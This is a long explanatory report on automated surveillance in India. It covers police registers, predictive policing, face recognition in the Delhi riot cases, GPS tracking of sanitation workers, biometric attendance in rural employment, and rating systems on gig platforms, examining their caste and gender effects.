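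In *AI-based policing*, the lawyers Sonavane and Bej describe the registers that police stations keep on habitual offenders, also called history-sheeters. An entry can include a person's caste, address, identifying marks, habits, property and associates, as well as the places they visit and how they supposedly commit crimes. Shortly before the 2019 national election, police rounded up scores of listed people, most of them from denotified tribes. Officers questioned them about their friends and assets and took their fingerprints. Such a round-up adds detail to a file even if nobody has committed a new offence.

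### The national crime database

Police are copying these registers into the Crime and Criminal Tracking Network and Systems (CCTNS), a national database that connects police stations. It also holds crime reports, photographs and fingerprints. Nikita Sonavane told Coda Story that it contains details of habitual offenders' friends and relatives.

A paper register was mainly useful to the officers of one station. If a man moved to another city for work, the police there would have had to write to his old station to learn about him. Once a clerk has entered his name and photograph into a database, an officer elsewhere can find his record in seconds. The officer sees the label "habitual offender" but may not see why someone applied it, or whether he was ever convicted. The results may also list his brother as an associate.

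Deleting caste from the database would still leave proxies for it, such as surnames, addresses and lists of relatives. The crime reports are also incomplete, because police sometimes refuse to register a Dalit family's complaint against a dominant-caste neighbour. Software trained on these records would learn from data that overrepresents some offenders relative to others.

### Court rulings on the registers

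The Supreme Court addressed police registers in *Amanatullah Khan* (2024), a case about a Delhi politician's history sheet. The judges told all states to consider regular audits by a senior officer, so that police do not list innocent people just because they come from disadvantaged communities. They cited studies alleging that police keep files on denotified tribes out of caste bias, but said they were unsure how reliable the studies were.

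In October 2024, India's Supreme Court struck down caste rules in state prison manuals, some of which classed members of "wandering" or "criminal" tribes as habitual offenders. Its order in *Sukanya Shantha versus Union of India & Ors* (2024) limits that label in prisons to people who meet the definition in a state's habitual-offender law. The court also ordered prisons to delete the caste column from their registers and police not to arrest members of denotified tribes arbitrarily. According to Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Caste Discrimination in Indian Prisons Case*, the main legal objection was that the manuals classed people by tribe instead of by anything they had done.

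Verdictum's *"Habitual Offender" Classification Is Constitutionally Suspect* reported that the judges called the classification itself constitutionally suspect, but they left the state laws in force. In October 2025, the court took up a challenge to Madhya Pradesh's definition of a habitual offender, which critics consider too vague, according to Supreme Today. A follow-up case on discrimination in prisons was pending in 2026, with a hearing listed for 15 May, according to Supreme Court Observer.

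None of these orders requires police to check old entries before uploading them to CCTNS. An audit that removes a man from his local register will do him little good if the national copy still lists him.

### Predictive policing and the feedback loop

Predictive policing software uses past records to estimate where crime is likely or who may commit it. The most common version is a hotspot map. One way to make the map is kernel density estimation, which assumes that each recorded crime raises the risk at nearby places and times, with the effect fading with distance. The software adds up these effects to give every street a risk score.

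Police find some crimes only where they look, which makes their records a weak basis for predicting crime. Suppose that two neighbourhoods have equal crime and that each patrol records one offence a day. Neighbourhood A gets 60 patrols, because the old registers list more suspects there, and B gets 40. Software that assigns patrols in proportion to recorded offences will repeat that split every day, and nobody will be able to tell from the records that the two places have equal crime. If commanders instead send 80 patrols to A, the predicted hotspot, and 20 to B, A will record 80 offences to B's 20 and look four times as dangerous.

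This loop is strongest for offences that police discover themselves, such as public drinking or gambling. It is weaker for crimes that victims report, because the owner of a stolen motorbike will usually call the police whether or not a patrol was nearby.

Delhi's police began developing the Crime Mapping, Analytics and Predictive System (CMAPS) with a unit of the Indian space agency in 2015. The system uses calls to the emergency number 100, CCTNS records and archived crime data, according to SFLC.in's *Tracing The Rise of Predictive Policing in India*. Emergency calls should weaken the feedback loop, but they introduce other distortions.

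### What researchers saw in Delhi

The sociologist Shivangi Narayan did fieldwork with Delhi Police in 2017, speaking to officers, call takers and the company that supplied the mapping software. She and Vidushi Marda used some of this fieldwork in a 2020 paper, *Data in New Delhi's Predictive Policing System*. Narayan described the findings in The Polis Project's *Predictive policing and the construction of the criminal*, and has since written an ethnography, *Predictive Policing and The Construction of The 'Criminal'*.

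Call takers assign each call a crime category. Some told Narayan that people in "posh areas" did not call the police and that poor people were always fighting. They also thought that many women who reported harassment mainly wanted to teach a man a lesson. The software then needs a location, but the address database was poor, and many homes in slums and temporary settlements have no standard address. A call from such a home could end up at the wrong point on the map.

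Marda and Narayan identify three kinds of bias in this process. Historical bias comes from past prejudice in the records, representational bias from covering some groups more fully than others, and measurement bias from errors in recording category or place. They conclude that the system disproportionately affects vulnerable groups.

Some of these biases make poor areas look worse, while others hide crime there. If a call taker dismisses a slum resident's complaint of harassment, the map will show less crime in that area than occurred. If wealthier people rely on private guards and do not call, their areas will look safer than they are. Narayan explains how errors arise, but does not count miscategorised calls, compare the map with an independent survey of victims or measure whether patrols changed. The overall size of the distortion is therefore unknown.

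In one conversation, an officer blamed "Muslim areas" for the city's crime. When Narayan pointed out that the officer's own maps showed no crime in those areas, the officer replied that the residents went elsewhere to steal. Narayan found that officers treated a map showing little or no crime in such an area as an exception, and any small rise in crime there as confirmation of their suspicions.

### The police case for the tools

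Indian police forces are short of staff and have large backlogs, and commanders must decide where to send their patrol cars. A map based on thousands of reports could be a better guide than one officer's instincts. Choudhary (2026), a retired police officer, co-wrote a paper describing a hotspot model tested with Delhi Police, and argues that accurate maps help police use limited resources well. The model can also use experts' knowledge. That could help when officers know about something too recent to appear in the records, but it could also bring in beliefs like those Narayan heard.

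Face search has a similar appeal. After the 2020 Delhi riots, the home minister told parliament that more than 25 computers were analysing footage to find the perpetrators. Watching it all by eye would have taken far longer. A search can also produce a lead when no witness knows a suspect's name. These are good reasons to use the software to find people to investigate, but police still need independent evidence before making an arrest.

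### How one-to-many face search works

Police usually have an image of a face but no name, so their software compares it with every photograph on file, whereas a ration shop compares a customer with only one stored record. The software returns a list of possible matches, each with a similarity score, and an officer then picks from the list.

Even a very small error rate produces many false matches in a large database. The invented figures below assume that the software wrongly matches one innocent person in 100,000, that the culprit is in the database, and that the software has a 90% chance of matching the culprit.

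| Photographs on file | Innocent people matched per search | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 million | 10 | 8% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 0.1% |

If the culprit is not on file, every match is wrong. A stricter threshold would shorten the list but would miss more culprits.

Only people on file can be falsely matched, so the make-up of the database matters even if the software is equally accurate on every face. Suppose a city of 20 million has a police database of 1 million photographs. A community of 400,000 has 100,000 members on file because police have watched it for generations. If each search produces ten false matches on average, one will be from that community and nine from the rest of the city. A member of the community is then more than five times as likely to be falsely matched as another resident.

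Putting everyone on file would remove this disparity but greatly increase the number of false matches. Delhi may be moving in that direction. A university trainer who works with its police told The Wire (*As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?*, 2025) that their facial recognition software was linked to Aadhaar and driving-licence databases. The police named only photographs of convicts and people with police files as sources, and refused to give a full list.

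### Delhi's threshold

Delhi Police said in reply to a 2022 RTI request that they treat a similarity score above 80% as a positive match. A lower score needs other supporting evidence, so officers can still pursue someone the software did not match.

A score of 80% is a particular program's measure of how similar two images are, not the probability that the match is right. The proportion of correct matches also depends on the size of the database. The Wire compares Delhi's threshold with a 2018 test by the American Civil Liberties Union, in which Amazon's software, also set at 80%, wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress with people who had been arrested. The test shows that an 80% threshold can produce false matches, but it does not provide an error rate for Delhi because scores from different products are not on the same scale.

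Innefu Labs, a supplier to Delhi Police, advertises 99.7% accuracy, but the police have not disclosed how accurate the software is in their own work. The police originally bought face recognition to find missing children, after a court order. In 2018 they told the Delhi High Court that its accuracy was 2%, and the following January the judges noted that it had not helped solve any missing-child cases. When the Internet Freedom Foundation asked about the legal basis for using the technology, the police cited the missing-children order, according to The Caravan. By then they were also using it in criminal investigations and to screen crowds at a political rally.

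### Arrests after the 2020 riots

The best-documented Indian cases come from the riots in north-east Delhi in February 2020. In 2022, the police said they had used face recognition to investigate more than 750 of the 758 riot cases and had presented the results as evidence. The Wire describes these cases as "solved" with the technology, but the police did not claim that.

In one case, police charged 29 people over the killing of a head constable, Ratan Lal. The investigating officer told The Wire that his team had identified all of them with video-enhancement and face recognition software. One of them, a Muslim man whom The Wire calls Ali, spent more than four and a half years in jail awaiting trial. His lawyer said the police matched street-camera images of people with onlookers' videos of the violence. According to the lawyer, the man in the video wore a white jacket and stood in profile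 far from the camera, while the street camera showed Ali in a different shirt and no jacket.

Another defendant, called Mohammed in the article, said the man identified as him was at least five inches taller. Both men lived nearby, so street footage of them proved little. Courts have granted bail to 27 of the 29 defendants and discharged one. In several bail orders, judges left the authenticity of the footage and the validity of its analysis for trial, so these orders do not establish whether the software was right.

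Police guidelines call for a prompt identification parade, in which a witness tries to pick the suspect out of a group. The Wire examined court papers covering at least 50 defendants and found no such parade for any of them. The omission was serious because a parade could have tested the software's result against a witness's memory. New sub-inspectors also get little training in face recognition, which takes up only one of the 2,620 teaching periods in their national syllabus.

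More than 80% of the riot cases decided so far have ended in acquittal or discharge, according to media reports cited by The Wire. This figure does not measure the software's error rate, because cases can also fail when witnesses change their accounts or investigators make other mistakes. To calculate that rate, researchers would need to know which defendants the software had matched and whether other evidence confirmed each match. Police do not have to tell defendants that they used the software.

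### Where the police stations and cameras are

The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's often-cited study *The Use of Facial Recognition Technology for Policing in Delhi* found that the technology would almost inevitably affect Muslims more than others. The study mapped the population served by each police station and treated areas with few residents per station as over-policed. It examined the lowest fifth, 34 areas with under 46,000 people each. Fourteen of these had few residents or contained important government or diplomatic buildings. Nearly half of the other 20 had a higher proportion of Muslims than Delhi's average of 12.86%.

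Quartz reported that this showed "Muslim-dominated" areas have more police stations. That overstates the result, because an area that is 15% Muslim would count as above average. Like the surname counts from Jharkhand, the result also lacks a baseline, here the proportion of all Delhi's police areas with an above-average Muslim share of the population.

The researchers did not claim that anyone had placed stations to target Muslims, and they acknowledged that their camera data, obtained through RTI requests, was too incomplete to show a pattern. They did not study caste. A later RTI reply to The Wire gave a total of 6,630 cameras across 50 police stations, with face recognition available on a tenth of them. A list of where those roughly 660 cameras are would allow a much better test.

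### Deployments elsewhere

Police officers on patrol in Telangana can photograph someone and search for the face with an app called TSCOP, which is linked to CCTNS and state databases. S.Q. Masood, who also took the state's ration-card cancellations to court, is challenging police use of facial recognition in the Telangana High Court. Telangana has had more facial recognition projects than any other state, according to an Internet Freedom Foundation study cited by ARTICLE 19. Street searches could widen the existing disparity, because officers choose whom to photograph as well as whom to put on file.

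Uttar Pradesh and Punjab have their own AI policing systems, and police in Odisha and Karnataka use drones with automated video analysis. A national face recognition system, first tendered in 2019, would connect the states' image databases, but SFLC.in describes its status as unknown. Police often refuse Right to Information requests about predictive systems, citing commercial confidence or broad legal exemptions. The national AI guidelines of November 2025 do not recommend independent oversight of law-enforcement AI, according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI Impact Summit 2026*.

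### Evidence on caste

There is much stronger evidence about who is in police files than about who is wrongly arrested because of them. Narayan, citing earlier research, writes that Dalit and Muslim men from slums are over-represented in registers of "bad characters" and habitual offenders. Sonavane and Bej say that police in some cities draw these lists overwhelmingly from denotified tribes, but acknowledge that nobody has documented the full extent of this. India has no official count of the denotified population, so researchers cannot calculate how over-represented these tribes are.

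No one appears to have published a count of wrongful arrests from face matches in India by caste. The known riot cases concern religion. Courts have found that police framed members of nomadic tribes without using such software. In *Ankush Maruti Shinde*, the Supreme Court acquitted six men it had earlier condemned to death, five of whom had spent 16 years in jail. The case shows how badly an investigation can go wrong for these communities, but not whether face search makes such errors more common.

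Police could provide the missing evidence by logging every search, including the people the software suggested as matches, the person officers chose, and the outcome of any arrest. An independent team could then ask a sample of the people in these logs their caste. Without the logs, even a careful survey of prisoners would miss people officers questioned and released.

### Cameras for women's safety

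Much of the money for camera surveillance came from the Nirbhaya Fund, which the government created for women's safety in 2013 after a fatal gang rape in Delhi. The Safe City project, launched in eight cities in 2018, received ₹29.2 billion, about two-thirds of the fund's initial allocation, according to figures in Data + Feminism Lab's *A woman's place is in a safe city*.

In January 2021, police in Lucknow, the capital of Uttar Pradesh, announced a plan for cameras that would detect distress in women's faces and alert officers. Facial expressions are a doubtful sign of distress, since a woman may frown at a phone message or keep a blank face while a man follows her. The police seem to have dropped the idea. In The Wire's *Watched but Unprotected* (2025), a technician lists actions the city's system tries to detect, such as hand-waving, fighting and stalking, but does not mention facial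 expressions.

That system has about 1,060 cameras, of which 700 run automated analysis and 100 have face recognition. It produces 5,000 to 6,000 alerts a day, and staff said only about 10% are valid. If 15 operators shared 5,500 alerts over a 12-hour day, each would have about two minutes per alert. The 10% figure doesn't account for incidents the cameras missed.

In March 2025, an auto-rickshaw driver abducted a 32-year-old woman from a Lucknow bus terminal at about 1:30 am, and she was later found dead. An investigating officer said none of the 163 cameras along the route had produced an alert that could have helped. The control room was then open only from 8 am to 8 pm, so no operator would have been on duty to read one. Her brother had called the emergency number repeatedly and believes a prompt patrol could have saved her.

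The Wire interviewed more than 15 women and transgender people in Lucknow. Only one felt safer near the cameras, and none had received help because of them. Most blamed the police's attitude and slow response. A 22-year-old transgender woman said officers had beaten her at a bus stand where she believed there were cameras. She feared retaliation, so she did not file a complaint. The sample was small and not random, so it cannot show how most women in Lucknow feel, but it includes people a typical survey might miss.

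Cameras may help as part of a wider effort. *A women's place is in a safe city*, a publication from the same research project, includes a speaker's account of a neighbourhood where residents collected safety data, police changed their patrols, guards carried whistles and a local politician installed cameras. The speaker said the area became safer but did not credit the cameras alone.

Maps of women's own reports can include harassment that never reaches the police. The Red Dot Foundation, a non-profit, collects such reports and uses them to press for better city planning, according to D+C. But these maps could mark poor areas as unsafe, the same worry Sambasivan's interviewees had about safety apps. Janata Weekly's *‘Safe City’ Project of the Uttar Pradesh Government* makes a similar objection to police hotspots, and adds that the project ignores violence at home. Mapping projects would be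 less likely to turn discomfort with a slum into a crime warning if they asked for details of each incident and kept them separate from general feelings of unease.

Tender documents for the Lucknow project call for its control room to connect to CCTNS, and for patrols to photograph "suspected persons" and check them against criminal records. The Wire could not establish whether the connection exists. If it does, police can use cameras paid for in the name of women's safety to search the habitual-offender files, which include details of listed people's wives, mothers and sisters.

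## Tracking and rating workers

Police in Lucknow watch the streets from a control room, and municipal officials in Chandigarh, a city north of Delhi, have used one to watch street cleaners. Public bodies and companies across India use watches, phones and apps to decide who was at work, who gets the next job and who gets paid. Many of these workers can't easily refuse to be tracked, because they would have no work if they did.

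### GPS watches for sanitation workers

Chandigarh introduced smartwatches for its sanitation workers in 2019. According to Undark's *In India, Digital Snooping on Sanitation Workers*, each watch has a GPS tracker, a microphone, a SIM card for calls from supervisors and a camera for sending photographs as proof of attendance. Officials see each worker as a green dot on a live map while the watch is on. Biometric Update's *City in India requires smartwatches for surveillance on sewer workers*, which draws on Undark's reporting, says 4,000 of the city's sanitation workers wore the watches and could lose a day's pay for leaving their set route.

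Systems like this usually compare the watch's position with a boundary drawn on a map and raise an alert when the watch crosses it. This is a crude test of whether anyone is sweeping, since a worker can stand in the right lane all morning without triggering an alert. Walking around the corner to find a toilet may trigger one, and so may a GPS error, because tall buildings can shift a reading by tens of metres, enough to place a sweeper in the next street. A flat battery can also look like absence. The harm therefore depends on what supervisors do with the alerts. No city appears to have published how many alerts led to pay cuts, or how many workers got the money back.

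The Wire reported that Nagpur rented about 8,000 tracking watches for sanitation and water staff at ₹207 each a month, or about ₹1.7 million a month in total. Panchkula, next to Chandigarh, spent ₹3.5 million on tracking in nine months. CMI, a Norwegian research institute, contrasts that spending with the shortage of gloves, masks and sewer-cleaning machines in a country where 110 people died cleaning sewers and latrines in 2019. In 2020, HuffPost India listed seven other cities with similar systems, including Mysore, Indore and Lucknow. Worldcrunch later put the total at more than a dozen.

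Many of the workers tracked in Panchkula were Dalits on temporary contracts, and HuffPost India describes dominant-caste supervisors following their movements and cutting their pay. The caste disparity comes mainly from the choice of whom to track. Even a perfectly accurate watch would put most of the burden on Dalits if a city gave it only to sweepers. Workers in other jobs also wore the watches. In a Thomson Reuters Foundation article on Scroll, Anil Sharma, a municipal gardener in Chandigarh for 25 years, said the city wanted to make him "a bonded labourer". Munesh, another Chandigarh worker, compared the watch to "an iron shackle around our necks".

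The city defends the watches as a way to make attendance transparent and stop workers from sending substitutes. Substitution is a real problem, and it follows caste lines. The Valmikis are a Dalit caste long confined to cleaning. In Jodhpur, Rajasthan, ThePrint found people from other castes who held permanent sanitation jobs but would not do the work. They gave part of their salary to an inspector, who recruited Valmikis as substitutes and marked the absent employees as present. One substitute, Pushpa, had repeatedly applied for a permanent job without success.

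Jodhpur also has an attendance app, but it will not prevent the fraud if the inspector controls the entries. A watch would not prevent it either, since the employee can give it to the substitute. A face check might prevent it, but Pushpa would then lose her income while the man whose work she does kept his job. To help her, the city would have to give the post to the person doing the cleaning.

Official responses to complaints have been slow. In May 2022, after reports of tracking in Ranchi, the All India Lawyers' Association for Justice and the digital rights campaign Save Our Privacy wrote to the National Commission for Safai Karamcharis, the official body for sanitation workers. They also sent right to information (RTI) requests to four cities. Chandigarh confirmed that it used "human tracking watches", according to Save Our Privacy's *6 months on, still no update from municipal corporations*.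 Save Our Privacy's *The National Commission for Safai Karamcharis takes action to protect sanitation workers* reported that the commission had taken up the complaint, but six months later the campaigners were still waiting for an update from the cities.

### Photographs as proof of work

Women make up 61.65% of participants in the rural employment guarantee, according to official figures in Prokerala's *Workers listed under VB-G RAM G job scheme touch 10.88 crore* (2026). Members of Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes have usually done more than a third of the work, well above their share of the population.

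In 2021, the government introduced an attendance app called the National Mobile Monitoring System (NMMS). The Ministry of Rural Development told parliament that the app requires two time-stamped, geotagged photographs of the workers each day. Workers lose the day's wage if either photograph is missing. *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) reports that officials ran a pilot at a single worksite in Rajasthan after Chakradhar Buddha's right-to-information request revealed that there had been none. The journalist Varsha Bansal told Rebelo that an engineering student who had helped build an app for the programme at a hackathon said the government deployed it before it was fully working.

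The photographs did not stop fraud. Decode found pictures of vegetation filed as attendance on three muster rolls, the lists of workers at a site. The app could therefore accept false proof of attendance and still deny a wage to a woman who had worked all day without a signal.

The government responded by introducing face authentication. Each worker completes eKYC once to provide a reference photograph linked to Aadhaar. The app then compares the daily photographs with it and records attendance only if the face matches, according to LibTech India (2025). Worksites began using face authentication in March 2026, but officials found that people were holding up photographs of absent workers, the Telugu newspaper Andhra Jyothy (2026) reported.

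On 23 October 2026, the rural development minister, Shivraj Singh Chouhan, launched another version of the NMMS app, built with the engineering institute IIT Madras, according to Orissa Diary's *Shri Shivraj Singh Chouhan Launches Enhanced NMMS App Version* (2026). It adds a liveness test and a security check on the phone. It can store attendance offline and upload it later, which should help at sites without a signal. The Hindi newspaper Naidunia (2026) reported that older and disabled workers will have an alternative. It also reported that the government will release wages only after software has looked for duplicate photographs and officials have checked the electronic record of the work.

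The ministry has not published the app's rejection rate, but even a small error rate matters when people face the check every day. If the app wrongly rejected 2% of genuine faces and a worker needed two matches to be paid, she would lose about 4% of her working days. The average household got 42.92 days of work in the 2025–26 financial year, so it would lose 1.7 days' pay, or about ₹480 at the current average wage of ₹283. Most of the loss would probably fall on the few workers whose faces the software handles badly.

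The penalty for suspected fraud may do more harm than the face check itself. Chouhan said that if the system finds fake attendance, funds for that project stop automatically until someone corrects the problem. According to Andhra Jyothy, the stop applies to the whole project, so one false entry could delay the wages of everyone who worked on it. Hindustan Times' *AI to drive planning, audits, fraud detection under VB-G RAM G* (2026) reported that humans would make the final decision on irregularities found by AI. This helps protect workers from wrongful accusations, but it doesn't help families who need the money while an official decides.

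### Aadhaar wages and shrinking worker rolls

A worker's job card, Aadhaar record and the bank account linked to it must match before she can be paid. The government made this payment route compulsory nationwide in 2024. Buddha told Rebelo that many Adivasis have several names with alternative spellings, and that a difference of one letter can exclude them. Women who change their names after marriage face a similar risk.

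Local officials were under pressure to link every job card, and they could raise the share of linked cards by deleting unlinked ones. Annual removals of workers rose from 14.9 million in 2021–22 to 55.3 million in 2022–23, according to parliamentary figures in LibTech India's *Sharp Fall in Worker Rolls During the Transition from MGNREGA* (2026). LibTech estimates that about 90 million workers were removed over three years. Officials often recorded the reason as "not willing to work" without holding the village hearing that the law required. Many of those removed had probably died, moved or never used the programme, but false reasons make it impossible to identify them from the records.

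The number of registered workers fell again during the eKYC drive of late 2025. LibTech India (2025) found that it dropped from 12.47 million to 11.05 million in Andhra Pradesh in six weeks. In Annamayya district, it fell by 27%. Andhra Pradesh had only about 4% of India's registered workers but accounted for about 59% of all deletions nationwide in roughly the same period. As with eKYC for ration cards, such a large difference probably reflects how local officials ran the drive. By the end of June 2026, the state's roll had partly recovered to 11.56 million.

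The new employment law took effect on 1 July 2026. LibTech compared the rolls from two days before with those from two weeks after. The percentages in the table are calculated from LibTech's counts.

| State | Registered workers, 29 June (millions) | Change in registered workers by 14 July | Change in active workers by 14 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telangana | 10.2 | −13.1% | −14.0% |
| Uttar Pradesh | 24.6 | −7.5% | −7.8% |
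| Bihar | 27.4 | −7.0% | −6.6% |
| Jharkhand | 10.6 | −1.6% | −2.5% |
| Odisha | 9.9 | −0.2% | −0.2% |
| Chhattisgarh | 7.8 | −0.01% | −0.005% |
| India | 270.0 | −2.5% | −2.4% |

Active workers are those who have worked in the current or previous three financial years, so a clean-up of dormant names cannot explain the loss of 2.6 million of them. LibTech is cautious about the cause because its figures are net changes between two dates, which do not record individual deletions or the reasons for them.

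According to official figures, the number of active workers also recovered, reaching 108.8 million in late September, slightly above the 108.4 million before the switch. Some of the workers dropped in July may have returned, or new workers may have replaced them. Only individual records could show how many of the dropped workers returned.

Chhattisgarh, Jharkhand and Odisha all have large Adivasi populations, but their rolls shrank far less than Telangana's, so the table does not support a simple claim that Adivasis were hit hardest. State totals can, however, hide large losses in particular villages. This is one of the few Indian programmes where researchers would not need to guess people's caste, because its household records include SC and ST status. The ministry could publish deletion rates for each group, but LibTech's briefing does not include any.

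A LibTech report released by the NREGA Sangharsh Morcha (2026), a national platform of workers' groups, found that 6.7 million fewer people got work in 2025–26 than in the year before. About 9.5 million active workers had not completed eKYC. According to the report, its data cannot show what caused the decline, which coincided with changes in policy, administration and technology. By August 2026, the number of active workers without eKYC had fallen to 5.7 million, according to *57 lakh active workers await e-KYC under new job scheme*, the exam-preparation site SuperKalam's summary of a news report.

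### The rules under the new employment law

Parliament passed the Viksit Bharat–Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin) Act, or VB-G RAM G, in December 2025, and it replaced MGNREGA the following July. Its text, in India Code's *The Viksit Bharat—Guarantee for Rozgar And Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* (2025), raises the guarantee from 100 to 125 days of work per household a year. It requires states to suspend work for 60 days during the sowing and harvest seasons and to pay any costs above an allocation set by the central government. The preamble includes biometric authentication, location-based monitoring of worksites and the use of AI for planning, audits and reducing fraud. States write their own schemes under the law, and Goa's includes biometric attendance and GPS monitoring, according to SCC Online's *VB-GRAM G Scheme, 2026*.

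Workers' groups had little time to influence the details. *Rural workers' groups demand halt to VB-GRAMG Act rollout* (Nitnaware, 2026) reported that the draft rules came out on 23 May, with comments due by 21 June. Three sets of final rules followed on 1 July, according to *New VB-G RAM G rules lay out MGNREGS transition framework* (Telangana Today, 2026).

The written protections are fairly good. The Press Information Bureau's explainer, *Viksit Bharat* (2026), says officials must not deny anyone work merely because eKYC is pending, and that workers can complete it at the worksite. An August notification reproduced in the Ministry of Rural Development's *Related to Aadhaar authentication for the VB G RAM G* (2026) says that if a face, fingerprint or iris scan fails, officials should offer another kind of scan or a one-time password where feasible. If neither works, they can accept a scan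 of the code printed on the worker's Aadhaar card. Workers don't need their own phone for this last option, which matters because half of rural women do not have one.

LibTech's field teams found that in some places in 2025 and early 2026, before the new law took effect, workers who had not completed eKYC or the face check were refused work. Migrants who were away during the drive had no chance to complete either. LibTech wants officials to stop deletions until workers can count on notice, a field visit, a village hearing and a quick appeal.

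Compensation for late wages is too small to put much pressure on anyone. Officials should pay within 15 days of closing the muster roll, and after that the worker earns 0.05% of the unpaid amount for each day of delay. On six days' average wages, about ₹1,700, that is less than one rupee a day. If a suspected fake photograph holds up payment for a month, the worker would receive about ₹25.

### Childcare and health workers

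India's anganwadi workers and its community health workers, known as ASHAs, are women from the places they serve. Governments have long treated them as volunteers and paid them an honorarium or per-task fees instead of a salary. They therefore often earn nothing extra for time spent entering data.

Rebelo reports that anganwadi workers in Tamil Nadu have to update apps from both the central and state governments. The Poshan Tracker app, which workers also use to scan the faces of pregnant women and mothers, keeps gaining new functions. Since 21 May 2025, the maternity scheme has used the app's face check for all new enrolments, according to NewsDrum's *Over 59 lakh women receive maternity benefits under PMMVY in 2025–26*. Officials say that reusing the check avoids duplicate verification. This may save the mother a step, but the anganwadi worker still has to get the scan to work.

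If a worker hands out food to 30 women a month and each check takes five minutes, she spends two and a half hours a month on face scans. If each check took ten minutes, as Decode recorded in a difficult case, she would spend five hours. In remote areas, workers also spend time travelling to find a signal. Failure rates don't include this time, because the scan eventually works.

Supervisors can also use the app to judge the worker. If she cooks and serves meals but they do not appear in the app, the centre may look closed. In 2021, Haryana told its ASHAs to install an app called MDM 360 Shield on their work phones. The ASHAs objected that it would let officials track their movements, and many refused.

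No national survey appears to have measured how many unpaid hours workers lose to these apps, or whether Dalit and Adivasi workers lose more. Adivasi workers in remote areas probably do, because the signal there is worse. Time diaries from a few hundred workers, along with each worker's caste and distance to the nearest usable signal, would be enough for a first estimate.

### Drivers, couriers and beauticians

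Platform companies' apps do much of what a manager would, though the companies call their workers independent partners. Urban Company, which sends beauticians, cleaners and repair workers to people's homes, is the best-known case involving women. In March 2025 it advertised "Insta Maids" within 15 minutes for ₹49 an hour, then changed the name to "Insta Help" after critics accused it of exploiting women from marginalised castes, according to Rebelo.

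Bansal's reporting on the company described targets that women salon workers could not meet and a feature that assigned jobs to them automatically. The company presented the feature as a way to avoid missing bookings, but it also means that a woman who has to collect a child at four o'clock cannot turn down a distant job before it is assigned to her. During protests in 2023, workers said the company might block their accounts if their average rating fell below about 4.7 out of 5 or if they cancelled more than four jobs a month. Automatic assignment makes the cancellation limit much harder to stay within, because a woman can use up her cancellations on jobs she never chose.

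Bansal found that the delivery company Swiggy linked couriers' health insurance to performance targets. A courier who falls ill and misses the target could lose the cover when he needs it.

Uber's face check can immediately stop a driver from working. The app asks for a selfie and compares it with the one on file. Bansal, reporting for MIT Technology Review, could not inspect the software, so in 2022 she surveyed drivers in five cities with the help of two journalism students. They collected 300 responses and kept 150 after cleaning the data. Almost half of those drivers said they had been locked out temporarily or permanently because of a selfie problem, and many blamed a haircut or a change in facial hair.

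The survey is good evidence that lockouts happened in several cities and that drivers lost income as a result. It does not show that Uber locked out half of its Indian drivers, because those who had been locked out had more reason to answer. The drivers were also guessing at the cause. Calculating a failure rate would require the company's own logs, which would also show whether darker-skinned drivers or the small number of women failed more often.

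Few surveys of platform workers record caste. One that did, *Prisoners on Wheels* (2024), covered more than 10,000 app-based drivers and couriers and involved a drivers' federation and researchers linked to the University of Pennsylvania. More than 60% of SC and ST drivers worked over 14 hours a day, compared with 16% of general-category drivers. This doesn't show that the apps gave SC and ST drivers worse jobs. They may have worked longer because they had bigger car loans or less family money to fall back on. Comparing drivers with similar debts in the same city would help separate the two explanations.

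Fairwork, a research project led from Oxford with a team in Bangalore, scores companies out of ten for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. In its 2024 ratings of 11 Indian platforms, Ola, Uber and the logistics firm Porter scored zero (Upadhyay, 2024). Only Urban Company and the grocer bigbasket earned the first point for pay, by adopting a minimum wage policy for all their workers (Fairwork, 2024). A zero means that researchers found too little evidence that a company met any of the standards, but it doesn't prove that the company broke them all.

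The scores reward written policies, which can coexist with harsh management. In the 2020 ratings, Fairwork (2021) gave Urban Company eight points, the highest of any platform, and Uber one. Three years later, Urban Company's beauticians were protesting about blocked accounts. Fairwork's report also credited Flipkart with efforts to hire women and physically disabled people for deliveries, and found that no platform was willing to negotiate with unions. The ratings do not measure whether a company's software treats workers differently by caste or gender.

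### How prejudice can enter a rating

A platform can apply the same rating threshold to everyone and still penalise Dalit workers, because customers' ratings can reflect caste prejudice. Suppose a platform blocks anyone whose average falls below 4.7, and two beauticians do equally good work that would earn each of them 4.8. One has a recognisably Dalit surname. If one in 38 customers gives her a single star because of it and the rest rate her fairly, her average falls to 4.7. Any higher proportion of such ratings would put her below the threshold.

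Gender can have a similar effect. A woman who leaves a customer's home because he harasses her may receive one star from him and use up a cancellation, so the incident counts against her twice. Appearance matters too, since customers see a photograph before the worker arrives. In 2025, Decode found that Urban Company had used generative AI to make workers' profile pictures look more "professional" without their consent. The edited pictures may bring in bookings, but they also reflect the company's judgment about which workers' faces needed improving.

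Nobody appears to have measured caste bias in Indian customer ratings. Job-application experiments have shown that some recruiters react to Dalit surnames, which makes bias in ratings plausible but doesn't show how large it is. A platform could measure it by showing workers' surnames to a random half of customers and hiding them from the rest. If Dalit workers received lower ratings only from customers who saw their surnames, prejudice would be the likely cause. The test would miss bias from customers who infer caste from an accent, a neighbourhood or a conversation at the door.

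Companies do have a reason to use ratings. Customers let strangers into their homes and cars, and a rating may be the only warning that a driver is reckless. The problem is blocking workers over small differences in their average rating. A company could ignore isolated one-star ratings without a specific complaint and have a person investigate serious complaints.

### Platform-work laws and the labour codes

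India's four national labour codes took effect on 21 November 2025. One of them, the Code on Social Security, is the first national law to recognise gig and platform workers. It provides for welfare schemes funded partly by platforms, which must contribute 1–2% of their annual turnover, capped at 5% of what they pay these workers. But the code defines such work as outside the traditional employment relationship, so it does not give drivers an employee's protection against dismissal. It also does not require anyone to explain an automated decision.

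Rajasthan passed the first state law for platform workers in 2023, and Bihar, Jharkhand and Karnataka followed in 2025. Rajasthan's law mainly creates a register of workers, a welfare board and a fee on each transaction. Karnataka's goes further by requiring companies to tell workers how to obtain information about automated systems that affect their fares, earnings and ratings. Companies must also take steps to prevent those systems from discriminating by caste, religion, gender or disability, and they generally have to give written reasons and 14 days' notice before ending a worker's contract.

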